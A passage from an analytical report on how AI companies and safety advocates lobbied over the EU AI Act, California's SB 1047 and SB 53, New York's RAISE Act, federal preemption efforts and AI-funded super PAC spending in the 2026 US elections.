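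The three governments therefore failed to get self-regulation, but the heaviest duties now applied only to the largest models, whereas Parliament's duties had covered foundation models generally. Mistral benefited because its models were smaller than the leading American ones and it published some of them openly. The evidence that its lobbying caused this is circumstantial. Mistral had asked for lighter rules, its government had argued for them, and the final text included some of what they wanted, but the government might have wanted to protect a national company without being asked. In February 2024, soon after the governments had endorsed the text, Mistral announced a partnership with Microsoft, which embarrassed people who had defended it as Europe's alternative to American technology.

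The Act left much of the detail to a code of practice, which independent experts wrote with comments from about a thousand participants. Corporate Europe Observatory complained that developers had access to separate workshops with the drafters. The final version, which the Commission published in July 2025, still asks developers of the most advanced models to assess the risk of losing control of those models. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Mistral signed the code. Meta refused, saying the code went beyond the Act, so privileged access evidently didn't give every developer what it wanted.

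That same month, the heads of more than 40 European companies called for a two-year pause of the Act's main obligations. The Commission refused, and the duties on general-purpose models took effect in August. In November it proposed the Digital Omnibus, which amended the Act when it became law in 2026. The Omnibus postponed the requirements for high-risk uses but did not abolish the duties on general-purpose models. The companies had asked for a delay, but the technical standards needed for compliance were also late, and the US government was pressing the EU to relax its technology rules.

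Over five years, developers and friendly governments narrowed the rules on general-purpose models but could not keep those rules out of the law, even though industry had most of the access. Industry accounted for 77 per cent of senior Commission officials' registered meetings on AI in 2023, according to one of Wei's experts, and Corporate Europe Observatory's count implies a higher share. The result also counts against the idea that existing policy nearly always stays in place. Leaving general-purpose models unregulated was no longer the easy option once the Commission had proposed a law and ChatGPT had made such models famous.

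### The industry's own case

Developers argue that officials need them because they have knowledge that nobody in government has. Wei and colleagues agree that some industry participation is desirable for this reason. For example, engineers who run tests can point out that a proposed rule would protect nobody because it requires a test no one can perform, before the rule becomes law. However, *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) argues that policymakers who recognise their own ignorance turn to the dominant companies, which have an interest in the answer.

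The former staffer in Wei's study saw a hearing on cryptocurrency where former senior officials who used to fight cybercrime represented a cryptocurrency exchange. They gave Congress useful information mixed with points that suited the company. Legislators can't easily separate the two without experts of their own. Wei and colleagues therefore recommend funding more technical staff in government and independent research outside it, so that officials could still take companies' advice but check it more easily.

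Companies also object to the cost of following different rules in different places. Meta, OpenAI and the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz have opposed state AI laws, arguing that a patchwork would make compliance difficult, according to *Big AI Spends Big On Lobbying*. This burden is real, particularly for a small company that sells across the United States, but it is an argument for a single rule, which could be strict or lenient. The EU adopted one law for 27 countries, and many developers still lobbied to weaken it. A company that cares mainly about consistency should be willing to accept a strict national standard to get it.

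The most common argument in Washington is that regulation would help China win an AI race. Wei's experts said companies regularly raise it with policymakers. If Chinese developers ignored the risks and moved ahead, a safety law that bound only American companies could leave the world no safer. This argument is weaker against rules that would slow developers less, and a duty to report serious incidents would slow them much less than a ban.

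Companies also draw opposite conclusions from the rivalry between the United States and China. Anthropic has supported strict limits on selling advanced chips to China. Nvidia makes the chips, and the limits cost it an estimated $50 billion in sales, so it has lobbied to relax them. It raised its lobbying budget from $640,000 in 2024 to $4.9 million in 2025, and its chief executive, Jensen Huang, met President Trump several times. Trump relaxed the restrictions in July 2025 and again in December. The timing suggests that Nvidia had some influence, but Huang's meetings may have mattered more than the lobbying budget, and Trump may have wanted the sales for his own reasons. Companies' warnings about China need as much scrutiny as AI developers' warnings about extinction when those companies have products to sell there or competitors to hold back.

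## What lobbying did to state AI laws and to the plan to override them

Congress has passed no law on the safety of frontier models, so American advocates and developers have fought over binding rules mainly in the states. California allows the closest comparison of the two groups, because both tried to influence the same bills and many of their requests are public.

As with the EU's AI Act, a change that matches a lobbying request doesn't prove that the request caused it. The evidence of influence is strong when a company asked for something specific that few others wanted and the legislator credits the company for the change, but weak when the legislator already had a good reason to make it.

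### SB 1047 before the amendments

Scott Wiener, a Democratic state senator from San Francisco, introduced SB 1047 in February 2024. Outside groups can sponsor bills in California, and the Center for AI Safety Action Fund was one of this bill's three sponsors. The fund is the political arm of the non-profit that published the 2023 statement on extinction. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's staff analysis, *SB 1047 (Wiener)* (2024), describes the 20 March version of the bill.

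The bill covered models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, and others likely to match their performance. Before training one, a developer had to judge whether it could rule out a "hazardous capability", meaning an ability that would make it much easier to cause mass casualties with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, or at least $500 million of damage through cyberattacks on critical infrastructure. The definition also covered a model's ability to do that much damage by itself, through conduct that would be a crime if a human did it. Advocates who fear losing control of AI could support that clause, but legislators could vote for every part of the bill without believing that AI might cause human extinction.

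A developer had to certify under penalty of perjury that it could rule out these dangers. Otherwise, it had to secure the model against theft, build in a way to shut it down completely, and write and follow a safety plan. It could not start training if an unreasonable risk of critical harm remained. It had 72 hours to report a safety incident to a new state office, the Frontier Model Division. The attorney general could ask a court to have a model shut down or deleted, and could seek a penalty of up to 10 per cent of the model's development cost, excluding labour, or up to 30 per cent for a later violation.

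The software industry association SIIA and other trade groups told senators on 8 May that the federal government should deal with the issue (SIIA, 2024). The Senate passed the bill that month by 32 votes to 1. The companies then wrote to lawmakers themselves. In June, Meta complained that the bill held developers to standards that didn't exist, according to the Washington Examiner's *Meta steps up criticism of California Democrats trying to regulate AI*. More than 130 start-up founders signed a letter from the investor Y Combinator claiming that developers could go to jail for failing to anticipate misuse.

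The Markup's *Why Silicon Valley Is Trying So Hard to Kill This AI Bill* (2024) explains that the perjury clause applied only to developers who lied to the state about a model's design or tests. By then the bill covered only models that cost more than $100 million or used very large amounts of computing power, so most start-ups were exempt. Opponents had a better argument that the bill could still affect exempt start-ups, since many build on models that larger companies release for free. Meta said developers might stop releasing these models if they were held responsible for everything users did with them.

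Warnings from AI company employees also changed the bill. In June, more than a dozen current and former staff of OpenAI and Google called for stronger whistleblower protections. They pointed out that existing law covered people who report illegal activity, but many of the risks that worried them were not yet illegal. An Assembly committee soon recommended expanding the bill's protections. The committee's chair, Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, said she had helped add them because insiders felt muzzled by non-disclosure agreements.

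One of those insiders, Daniel Kokotajlo, had left OpenAI and believes advanced AI could contribute to human extinction. He got a hearing partly because Vox had just reported that OpenAI made departing staff choose between their stock options and the right to criticise the company. The insiders' request was specific, and the legislator gave them credit. The largest companies put up little resistance, and The Markup found that Google, Meta and Microsoft said little about whistleblowers in their long letters.

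### What Anthropic asked for and what it got

Meta's head of public policy in California called SB 1047 "actually a really hard bill to red line and fix", according to the Los Angeles Times (2024). In a letter to the Assembly Appropriations Committee on 23 July, Anthropic (2024) proposed amendments and said it would support the bill if the committee adopted all of them. Anthropic wanted the bill to require each large developer to publish a safety plan and be honest about following it, but to let the developer decide what the plan contained. A developer would share liability for a catastrophe if its poor plan had contributed to it.

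Wiener amended the bill in committee on 15 August. Nathan Calvin, a lawyer at the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, lists the changes in *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview*, so they can be compared with Anthropic's requests.

| Anthropic's request | The amended bill |
|---|---|
| Companies publish their safety plans instead of filing them with a new office | Companies publish them and send them to the attorney general |
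| Courts consider the quality of the plan when judging whether a developer took reasonable care | Accepted |
| No Frontier Model Division | Division abolished, but an existing agency takes its main powers |
| Before any harm, the state acts only against a missing, false or ignored plan, or an imminent catastrophe | Penalties only for harm or an imminent threat, though courts can still issue injunctions |
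| No mention of perjury | Accepted |
| No rules on uniform pricing | Accepted |
| No identity checks on large cloud customers | Refused |
| No duties for those who spend less than $10 million adapting a model, or 10 per cent of its original cost if that is more | No duties below $10 million |
| 15 days to report an incident instead of 72 hours | Refused |
| Whistleblower rules only for employees, and only about safety plans | Lighter duties for contractors, otherwise refused |

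Wiener said publicly that he had accepted "a number of very reasonable amendments" that Anthropic proposed, according to Pluribus News' *AI ‘doomsday’ bill survives crucial Calif. test*. The $10 million figure also matches the one in Anthropic's letter, so Anthropic very probably influenced at least some of the bill's text.

But Wiener had other reasons for several of the changes. The start-up founders had attacked the perjury clause, and both small and large companies disliked the pricing rules. Dropping the new office made the bill cheaper, which mattered in a committee that examines what bills cost, and Wiener had already told a Y Combinator audience that he was open to dropping it. He also had an incentive to thank Anthropic, because a developer's approval made the bill look reasonable.

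Wiener conceded more on penalties than Anthropic had asked for. Anthropic would have let the state punish a company for lying about its safety plan even if no one had yet been harmed. According to Calvin, the amended bill let the state seek a civil penalty from a developer only if a violation had caused harm or an imminent threat. Someone else must have wanted that change, or Wiener made it to reassure the rest of the industry.

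Some amendments made the bill stricter. The public would now see redacted safety plans and audit reports, and auditors would have to follow binding state rules. Developers would still have to be able to shut a model down, but the bill no longer listed shutdown or deletion among the remedies a court could order.

### The veto

Anthropic (2024) wrote to Governor Gavin Newsom on 21 August that the amended bill was about halfway between Anthropic's own version and the original. It thought the benefits probably outweighed the drawbacks but said it was "not certain of this". Anthropic gave Newsom a possible reason to sign the bill but did not ask him to.

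OpenAI (2024) opposed the bill on the same day. It argued that Congress and federal agencies should regulate frontier models because the risks affected national security, and it asked for no changes to particular clauses. It gave examples of bills it supported, which would back the federal AI Safety Institute, give researchers access to computing power and expand AI education. As OpenAI described them, none required a developer to test a model or report an incident. Sam Altman had proposed a federal licensing agency the year before, but his company didn't mention the idea in its letter.

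OpenAI also quoted members of Congress who opposed the bill. Eight California Democrats had told Newsom on 15 August that they would support a veto. After reading the amendments, two of them, Lofgren and Eshoo (2024), welcomed the whistleblower protections and public reporting but still objected. They argued that nobody yet had reliable tests to base such a law on, and that the bill would drive open development out of California. They also feared that if only a few large companies had to comply, those companies would gain influence over the regulator.

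That last argument is about regulatory capture, and OpenAI had no obvious reason to supply it. Lofgren and Eshoo credited their committee's scientists, engineers and lawyers, who consulted both academics and industry. Their opposition can't simply be attributed to lobbying, though it was very useful to the lobbyists.

*U S Chamber of Commerce Newsom Letter SB 1047* (2024) asked Governor Newsom on 22 August to veto SB 1047. The legislature passed the bill anyway, by 49 to 15 in the Assembly (*Senator Wiener's Landmark AI Bill Passes Assembly*, from Wiener's office) and 29 to 9 in the Senate (*Senator Wiener's Landmark AI Bill Heads to the Governor*). Opposition in the Senate had grown from one vote to nine, but OpenAI, Google and Meta had failed to persuade either house to reject the bill.

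Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September. In *SB 1047 Veto Message* (Newsom, 2024), he argued that a threshold based on cost and computing power could miss smaller models that were just as dangerous, giving the public "a false sense of security". He also objected that the bill ignored whether a system was used in a high-risk setting and applied strict standards to even a large model's most basic functions. He wanted rules based on evidence about how AI was developing.

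The argument about high-risk settings resembles the companies' usual request to regulate uses of AI instead of the models. The argument about small models is a strange reason for a veto, because a law that covers only some dangerous models may still be better than no law. Newsom also rejected OpenAI's main point, writing that "a California-only approach may well be warranted", especially if Congress did nothing.

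His reasons therefore don't show that he simply did what the companies told him. He had warned legislators against over-regulating in May, before most of the companies' letters, and he began his veto message by noting that California has 32 of the world's 50 leading AI companies. A governor has reason to protect a large local industry even without lobbying. The lobbying probably made the veto more likely, but the record doesn't show whether he would have signed the bill without it.

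### SB 53

After the veto, Newsom convened a group of AI experts. Wiener then wrote a narrower bill, SB 53, which his office said would put the group's recommendations into law (*Senator Wiener’s Landmark AI Bill Awaits Newsom’s Decision*). Newsom signed it on 29 September 2025, exactly a year after the veto. KQED's *SF’s Anthropic Backs California AI Safety Bill After Newsom Vetoed 1st Attempt* reports that Anthropic was the first large AI company to endorse the bill.

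California's SB 53 requires the largest developers to publish safety plans, report serious incidents and disclose how they assess catastrophic risk, according to *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025), a summary by the law firm Goodwin. The bill, which became law in 2025, also includes whistleblower protections that insiders had asked for in 2024.

Legislators also softened SB 53 before passing it. An analysis by the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee lists late changes that limited some types of reportable incident to those that actually cause harm and excused false statements made reasonably and in good faith. Developers with annual revenue below $500 million got lighter duties. The maximum penalty fell from $10 million to $1 million.

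SB 53 looks much like Anthropic's 2024 proposal. Each company decides what its safety plan contains and has 15 days to report most incidents, the deadline Wiener had refused to give Anthropic a year earlier. But in one respect the law is weaker than what Anthropic had offered to support. Anthropic had accepted that a developer should share liability if a poor plan contributed to a catastrophe, and SB 53 contains no such rule.

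The veto is the most likely reason the next bill was weaker. Wiener needed a bill that Newsom would sign, and after 2024 he knew roughly what Newsom would accept. If lobbying helped cause the veto, it also indirectly weakened the next bill. Advocates did gain one requirement that is especially relevant to loss of control. According to the text from the California Legislature, large developers must send the state confidential summaries of any assessments of catastrophic risk from using their models internally. This matters because a company could lose control of a model before releasing it, and a law that covered only released models would not apply.

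### New York, Illinois and the return of audits

New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025. Its author, Alex Bores, later ran for Congress, and an industry super PAC attacked him in one of its first two advertisements. Popular Information's *The AI industry’s $100 million play to influence the 2026 elections* reports that the version the legislature passed required large developers to publish their safety plans and report serious incidents to the attorney general. It also required them to ensure that their models posed no unreasonable risk of mass casualties or of losses above $1 billion, so a developer that couldn't make a model safe enough would have to hold it back.

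Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act in December 2025, after legislative leaders agreed to amend it. The amendments followed in early 2026 and replaced much of the text with wording close to California's. They removed the ban on releasing a model that poses an unreasonable risk, and cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million for a first violation and from $30 million to $3 million for later ones. New York kept its shorter deadline for reporting incidents and created an office to oversee developers.

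Hochul's changes suited the companies, but wanting the same rules as California was reason enough to make them. She could copy California's wording because Newsom had already rejected a stricter bill. Lobbying in one state can therefore affect the law in another, even if no company lobbies the second governor.

| Provision | SB 1047, March 2024 | SB 1047, as vetoed | SB 53, as signed | RAISE Act, as passed | RAISE Act, final |
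|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ban on releasing a model that poses an unreasonable risk | Yes, and on training it | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Ability to shut a model down | Yes | Yes | No | No | No |
| Third-party audits | Where appropriate | Mandatory | No | No | No |
| New liability for a catastrophe | Yes | Yes, and a poor safety plan counts against the developer | No | No | No |
| Deadline for incident reports | 72 hours | 72 hours | 15 days, or 24 hours if people are in imminent danger | 72 hours | 72 hours |
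| Maximum penalty for a first violation | 10% of the model's cost | 10% of its computing cost, only for harm or an imminent threat | $1 million | $10 million | $1 million |

The surviving provisions require companies to disclose what they are doing. None of the provisions that would have let a state stop a release or made a developer pay for a catastrophe survived. Disclosure still helps advocates and legislators, who can hold a company to its published plan or use an incident report to argue for a stricter law.

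Illinois added its own frontier safety law, SB 315, in 2026, and California again considered outside checks with SB 813 and AB 1405. As first proposed, SB 813 would have let approved private bodies certify AI models and given developers a legal defence if a certified model hurt someone. AB 1405 began as a plan for a public register of AI auditors.

By then, developers had become more willing to accept audits. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reports that Representative Sam Liccardo, whose district covers much of Silicon Valley, said in September 2026 that both large developers and safety advocates already supported third-party auditing. Advocates may want auditors to expose dangerous models, while developers may want the protection in court that a certificate like the one in the first version of SB 813 would give them.

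### The ten-year moratorium

The industry's largest request in Washington was for preemption, a federal law that would override the states' AI laws. OpenAI and the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz "aggressively lobbied" for it in 2025, according to Popular Information. Senator Ted Cruz led an attempt to add a ten-year moratorium on state AI regulation to the Republicans' budget bill, without offering any federal safety rules in return. On 1 July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the moratorium.

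Much of the opposition came from people who had never campaigned about extinction. Seventeen Republican governors objected to losing their powers, and 40 state attorneys general wanted to keep enforcing laws on scams and fake sexual images. Child-safety groups worried about chatbots. Senator Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican whose state protects musicians from AI imitations of their voices, negotiated a compromise with Cruz and then abandoned it. Transformer's *Another preemption defeat shows the AI industry is fighting a losing battle* also lists Steve Bannon, Bernie Sanders and AI safety advocates as opponents.

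Safety advocates had a lot to lose from the moratorium, which would have blocked both SB 53 and the RAISE Act. Anthropic shared their interest and also lobbied against it. But a senator could vote with them for other reasons, such as protecting country singers or a governor's authority, and Blackburn's later bill suggests that the risk of extinction had not motivated her. *Trump and GOP Lawmakers Push for New National AI Legislation* (Lennett, 2026) reports that in March 2026 she proposed her own bill to override state AI laws, which she presented as protection for "children, creators, conservatives, and communities".

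The 99 to 1 vote also makes the opposition look more united than it was. Cruz himself voted to remove the moratorium once he knew he would lose. Many senators disliked this version, which took powers from the states and put nothing in their place, but they would have considered another version.

Supporters of preemption tried again that autumn, through the annual defence bill. Transformer reports that President Trump endorsed the attempt shortly after a White House visit by Nathan Leamer, whose organisation gets money from Andreessen Horowitz and from Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president. The timing suggests that Leamer had some influence, but Trump already opposed AI regulation. In December the House majority leader, Steve Scalise, conceded that the defence bill wasn't the best place for the measure.

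### The executive order and the states' answers

Trump acted without Congress on 11 December 2025 by issuing Executive Order 14365. It directed the Justice Department to set up a task force to sue states over their AI laws, and made states with "onerous" laws ineligible for some federal broadband money. Popular Information reports that a leaked draft of the order drew directly on a memo Andreessen Horowitz had published in September. The draft and the memo both relied on the Commerce Clause, the part of the Constitution that gives Congress power over trade between states, to argue that states may not heavily burden AI companies.

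The firm published an unusual legal argument and the government's draft then used it, which is better evidence of influence than Leamer's visit. But the order gave the firm much less than a law would have. Alan Butler, head of the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), argued that a president has no authority to eliminate state laws, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026). Hochul signed the RAISE Act days after the order. By June 2026 the administration's effort had stalled in the courts, according to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026). The Standard reports that a later order, number 14409, rules out mandatory licensing of new models before release.

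A lawsuit can put pressure on a state before a judge rules. Colorado passed a law in 2024 to prevent discrimination by AI systems in decisions such as hiring. Elon Musk's company xAI and the Justice Department sued, and in May 2026 Governor Jared Polis signed a weaker replacement that mainly requires companies to notify people. EPIC complained that the replacement dropped "many important safety and testing requirements". The lawsuits may have hastened the change, but Polis had expressed doubts about the original law when he signed it, and legislators had already postponed it once.

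In Connecticut, the Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), a trade group for technology companies, opposed a broad AI bill at a hearing in March 2026 and in May asked Governor Ned Lamont to veto it. He signed it, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). In Utah, a Republican legislator, Doug Fiefia, withdrew a bill that would have required safety plans, incident reports and whistleblower protection. He plans to bring it back, so its opponents may have delayed it by only a year.

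CCIA counted 1,134 state AI bills in 2025, of which 131, or about 12 per cent, became law. Because so many bills fail anyway, cases such as SB 1047, which both chambers passed before Newsom vetoed it, are much more informative about lobbying than a count of failed bills.

### The FRONTIER Act

After two defeats in Congress, supporters of preemption had to offer concessions. On 4 June 2026 Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, published a 269-page draft bill. For three years, it would stop states from regulating how companies develop AI models, but states could still regulate how people use AI. In exchange, developers with more than $500 million in revenue would have to publish safety plans, report serious incidents and pay licensed independent auditors to check them every six months.

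On paper, these duties were stricter than those in SB 53, which requires no audits. The draft also allowed penalties of up to $1 million per violation per day. Its definition of catastrophic risk included a model acting harmfully without meaningful human oversight, if that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage.

Unions, consumer advocates and a House Democratic commission on AI rejected the draft within hours, according to Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026). The draft would have overridden a California law that makes developers publish summaries of their training data, and parts of another California law on labelling AI-generated content. These provisions have little to do with catastrophe, so a safety advocate might have given them up to get audits, but a group that cares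 mainly about copyright or privacy had no reason to accept that trade.

Fiefia objected to the freeze even though his own bill was about safety plans and incident reports. "Three years is a lifetime in AI," he said at a debate in December, according to *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026). If Congress set the wrong rules, states could not correct them until the freeze ended. He was willing to leave catastrophic risks that cross state lines to the federal government, which is roughly what OpenAI had requested in 2024.

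Obernolte and Trahan split the draft into smaller bills and introduced the part on catastrophic risk, the FRONTIER Act, on 23 July. Its preemption clause was narrower than the draft's and would stop states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on AI developers about risk transparency, outside audits and incident reports. Obernolte hoped for a committee hearing in November and a vote in December.

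Democrats then won both chambers of Congress in the 3 November election. On 19 November Trahan published an outline that turned the clause into "floor preemption", under which a federal law sets a minimum and stricter state laws survive. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026), citing Politico, reports that the new version would also require more incident reports, as well as disclosure and audits for recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help to build their successors with little human involvement. Obernolte had not agreed to the changes, and Trahan was prepared to go ahead without him.

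The election explains the rewrite better than anyone's lobbying does. Trahan had needed a Republican partner while Republicans controlled the House, and sixteen days after they lost it, she proposed terms closer to what consumer groups and state officials wanted. The duty on recursive self-improvement is closer to the danger that advocates describe in open briefings than anything in SB 53 is. It came after a summer of incidents with AI agents as well as many warnings, so advocates can claim some influence but can't show how much.

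A federal minimum would not give the industry what it asked for, because companies would still have to follow stricter rules in some states. CCIA's head, Matt Schruers, said at the December debate that the real question was whether the country had "a harmonized national approach". CCIA estimates that overriding state laws would save the federal government about $600 billion by 2035. About $561 billion of that is extra tax revenue that CCIA's own economist expects from faster adoption of AI, so the estimate depends almost entirely on his assumptions.

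For once, delay has worked against the developers. In July 2025 they were asking Congress to override state laws and offering no safety rules in return. Within a year the leading bill required audits, and by November it no longer overrode the state laws developers most disliked. Each new state law also gives its supporters something to defend in Washington. Trahan's version would still need Trump's signature and, like most bills, 60 votes to advance in the Senate, where Democrats will hold 56 seats.

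## AI money in the 2026 US elections

AI investors and executives spent heavily on the midterm elections of 3 November 2026, but the results weakened the industry's plan to override state AI laws. They used super PACs, which can advertise for or against candidates but can't give them money. Supporters of stricter rules also used super PACs, partly with an AI company's backing.

### How a fund can influence legislators it never pays

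An election fund can influence legislators without spending anything on their races. If it helps defeat one legislator who wrote a strict AI law, others may decide that writing a similar law is too risky. The threat is greatest for whoever acts first. If a fund can afford to attack three candidates and ten legislators sponsor a bill, each has a 30 per cent chance of being attacked, but a legislator who sponsors it alone is almost certain to be attacked.

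This can work even if voters don't care about AI, because the fund can advertise on issues they do care about. The Los Angeles Times' *'I got crushed'* (2026) describes an advertisement, paid for with AI industry money, that praised an Oregon Democrat for standing up to drug companies. Fortune (2026) reports that AI and cryptocurrency groups in the Illinois primaries mostly promised to fight President Trump. Politicians can find out who paid for the advertisements, even if most voters never do.

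If the threat of attack keeps legislators from sponsoring the bill, the fund has nobody to attack and spends little. Low spending may therefore mean either that the threat worked or that the fund gave up.

The cryptocurrency industry's super PAC, Fairshake, provided the model for AI election spending. It put $200 million into the 2024 elections to support friendly candidates of both parties, according to CNBC's *What AI companies want for the millions they're spending on elections* (2026). Congress then passed a law on stablecoins, which are digital tokens tied to a currency such as the dollar. But Trump also wanted that law, so it's unclear how much Fairshake's money contributed.

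### Leading the Future, Public First and the smaller funds

Leading the Future began in August 2025, using Fairshake's approach. Josh Vlasto, a Fairshake spokesman, runs it with the Republican strategist Zac Moffatt. Its main committee passes money to Think Big, which works in Democratic races, and American Mission, which works in Republican ones. A related non-profit, Build American AI, can run issue advertisements without naming its donors. The group also sent candidates a questionnaire on AI policy. Transformer's *The GOP consultancy at the heart of the industry's AI fight* suggests it may have planned to score them, as a crypto group had done.

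The network's largest donors were OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife, who gave $25 million, and the venture capitalists Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, who each gave $12.5 million in 2025 and more in 2026. OpenAI says it is independent of the network, although its policy chief reportedly helped conceive it. The network claimed to have raised $125 million by the end of 2025, while its main committee had reported $50.3 million. The larger figure presumably includes pledges and the non-profit's money. Since $125 million would pay for about 15 attacks on the scale of the one against Alex Bores, legislators had reason to take the threat seriously.

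Leading the Future (2025) says it supports candidates who want a "smart, clear, and consistent national regulatory framework for AI". NOTUS reporters, cited in the newsletter HR NEWS (2026), call this a euphemism for stopping states from enforcing their own AI laws. Supporting both parties also caused trouble for the network. Popular Information reports that a person close to Trump called the network's hiring of a Democratic operative "a slap in the face".

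Two former members of Congress, the Democrat Brad Carson and the Republican Chris Stewart, founded Public First as a counterweight. It too has a committee for each party, along with a bipartisan committee and a non-profit, Public First Action. The non-profit had raised $80 million, half of it from Anthropic, according to Scripps News.

Public First couldn't use Anthropic's first $20 million to influence federal elections, a condition that nobody disclosed for about two months (Transformer's *Anthropic's donations can't be used to influence elections*). The condition probably restricts the group less than it seems to. On the usual reading of tax rules, such a non-profit must keep election spending below half of its total, so each dollar of Anthropic's money that it spends on educating the public lets it spend almost a dollar of other people's money on elections. Transformer also points out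 that while everyone assumed Anthropic was paying for advertisements, Public First looked strong enough to protect politicians who supported regulation. It could reassure them without spending the money, in the same way that a hostile fund can frighten them.

Both sides therefore received AI money from donors with commercial interests. The two networks' positions were closer than the contest suggested. Both supported some safety rules, and Carson told CNBC he could accept a federal law that overrode state laws if it dealt with the problems comprehensively.

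*Pro-AI super PAC launches first candidate ads* (Gold, 2025) reports that Meta set up the American Technology Excellence Project partly to oppose state AI regulation. Guardrails Alliance, a super PAC supported by labour groups, launched in June 2026 to oppose industry-backed candidates.

### The campaign against Alex Bores

Leading the Future chose Bores, who wrote New York's RAISE Act, as its first target. He was running in the Democratic primary for a Manhattan seat that Jerry Nadler was giving up. In its first advertisement against him, in December 2025, the fund said his AI law would "crush innovation" and cost New York jobs. By contrast, its advertisement for a Texas Republican the same week never mentioned AI. The advertisement against Bores also claimed that groups funded by Sam Bankman-Fried, the convicted founder of a crypto exchange, were backing him. Popular Information found that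 claim false. Bores had received donations from people in effective altruism, a movement Bankman-Fried once supported.

The network spent about $8.2 million against Bores. Public First spent about $13.2 million to support him according to federal filings, or $15 million according to a Bloomberg report that NDTV Profit republished. On 23 June he lost to Micah Lasher, a fellow member of the state Assembly. With 85 per cent of votes counted, Lasher had 39.1 per cent and Bores had 35 per cent.

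Leading the Future was at most partly responsible for Bores's defeat. Nadler, Governor Kathy Hochul and the former mayor Michael Bloomberg had endorsed Lasher, and a super PAC that Bloomberg supported spent $10 million on him. Bores's AI-funded supporters outspent his AI-funded opponents. He trailed in outside spending only when Bloomberg's side is included, with between $13 million and $15 million spent for him and about $18 million for his opponents' side.

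The attack may even have helped Bores. Nathan Calvin, now general counsel of the advocacy group Encode AI, told Axios that Bores had been polling in single digits before the fund got involved and that the backlash raised him to within a few thousand votes of winning (Axios' *AI money finds resistance on the campaign trail* (2026)). Calvin has an interest in this explanation because he wants stricter AI laws, and at least $13 million of advertising supporting Bores could also explain the rise. Bores lost a crowded race by four points, which is too close to know what would have happened without the money.

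The result also gained the industry very little in policy, because Lasher had co-sponsored the RAISE Act and supports a pause in building data centres. Leading the Future came to support the final, weaker version of the act but continued to oppose Bores, largely because he had pushed for a stronger one. Other legislators could therefore see fairly precisely what the group would punish.

But it is unclear what other legislators learned from this. They saw that a legislator who wrote an AI safety law could draw an $8 million attack, but also far more money in support and national fame. The fund's donors seem to have found the episode uncomfortable. After complaints from OpenAI employees, Brockman dropped a planned second donation of $25 million. Ron Conway, the only named Democrat among the donors, said through a spokesperson in October that he wouldn't give again.

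### What the funds spent and won

After the November election, Bloomberg counted 41 winners among the 48 candidates Leading the Future backed, with two of their races still undecided, including Senator Cindy Hyde-Smith's in Mississippi. Public First backed 17 candidates, and 10 won, including Scott Wiener, who wrote California's SB 1047 and SB 53, and Manny Rutinel, an architect of Colorado's AI law.

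Spending totals differ widely because they cover different things, though counts up to the summer were close. CNBC counted at least $44 million from the two networks by the end of June, and OpenSecrets counted $43.3 million from all AI-focused super PACs by mid-July, according to WYSU (2026). Citation Needed, a site that tracks federal filings, gave a similar figure in July. HR NEWS relays a later analysis by The Intercept. UA.News' *Two AI-linked committees spent $4.8 million backing Graham, who lost* relays TechCrunch's total for Leading the Future's spending in the primaries, so the networks can be counted separately.

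| Count | What it covers | Leading the Future | Public First |
|---|---|---|---|
| Citation Needed, July | Reported spending for or against federal candidates | $24.7 million | $20.8 million |
| The Intercept, to 26 October | The same | $34.8 million | $24.4 million |
| Bloomberg, after the election | Midterm spending more broadly | at least $54 million | over $63 million |

Part of the gap between the last two rows comes from state races, which federal totals exclude. Leading the Future spent over $2 million on Byron Donalds, who was running for governor of Florida. The rest of the gap probably includes spending in the final week and the non-profits' advertisements. Public First's $63 million is its own figure, and may well include advertisements that don't necessarily count as election spending, such as one that praised Representative Josh Gottheimer and asked voters to call him. Leading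 the Future therefore spent more than Public First by the narrower measure but less by the broader one. Elon Musk spent over $445 million, nearly four times as much as both networks combined.

Reports of spending on the most expensive defeat differ in a similar way. Senator Darline Graham, a South Carolina Republican, lost a state that Trump had won by 18 points in 2024. Bloomberg reports that Leading the Future spent more than $4.1 million supporting her, while TechCrunch reports that $4.8 million came from American Mission and Building the Future, a new super PAC closely linked to the network.

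Leading the Future's success rate of 85 per cent looks much better than Public First's 59 per cent, but neither measures influence. Suppose that 40 of Leading the Future's 48 candidates already had a 98 per cent chance of winning, and the other eight had a 25 per cent chance. Without any help, they would be expected to win

40 × 0.98 + 8 × 0.25 = 41.2 seats.

Now suppose Public First backed eight candidates of the safe kind and nine of the risky kind:

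8 × 0.98 + 9 × 0.25 = 10.1 seats.

These made-up odds reproduce both results even though the money has no effect in this example. The two funds differ only in how many safe candidates they chose. In the 40 safe races, even perfectly effective advertising would have added less than one seat on average.

Leading the Future supported Representative Julia Letlow for the Senate in solidly Republican Louisiana and Representative Kevin Hern, the front-runner, in Oklahoma, according to Fox News' *Trump-backed candidates score major boost from deep-pocketed AI Super PAC* (2026). Only about 5 per cent of the two networks' direct spending, roughly $3 million, went to contested general-election races. Most of the network's candidates in competitive races lost, according to the Daily Caller News Foundation's *So Much For 'Leading The Future'*, which cites WIRED.

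The Democratic landslide also makes those losses hard to interpret, because Graham, Aaron Flint in Montana and Laurie Buckhout in North Carolina were all Republicans. Graham got 46.5 per cent of the vote, so the advertisements could have gained her two points and she would still have lost. Several Republicans backed by Public First lost too.

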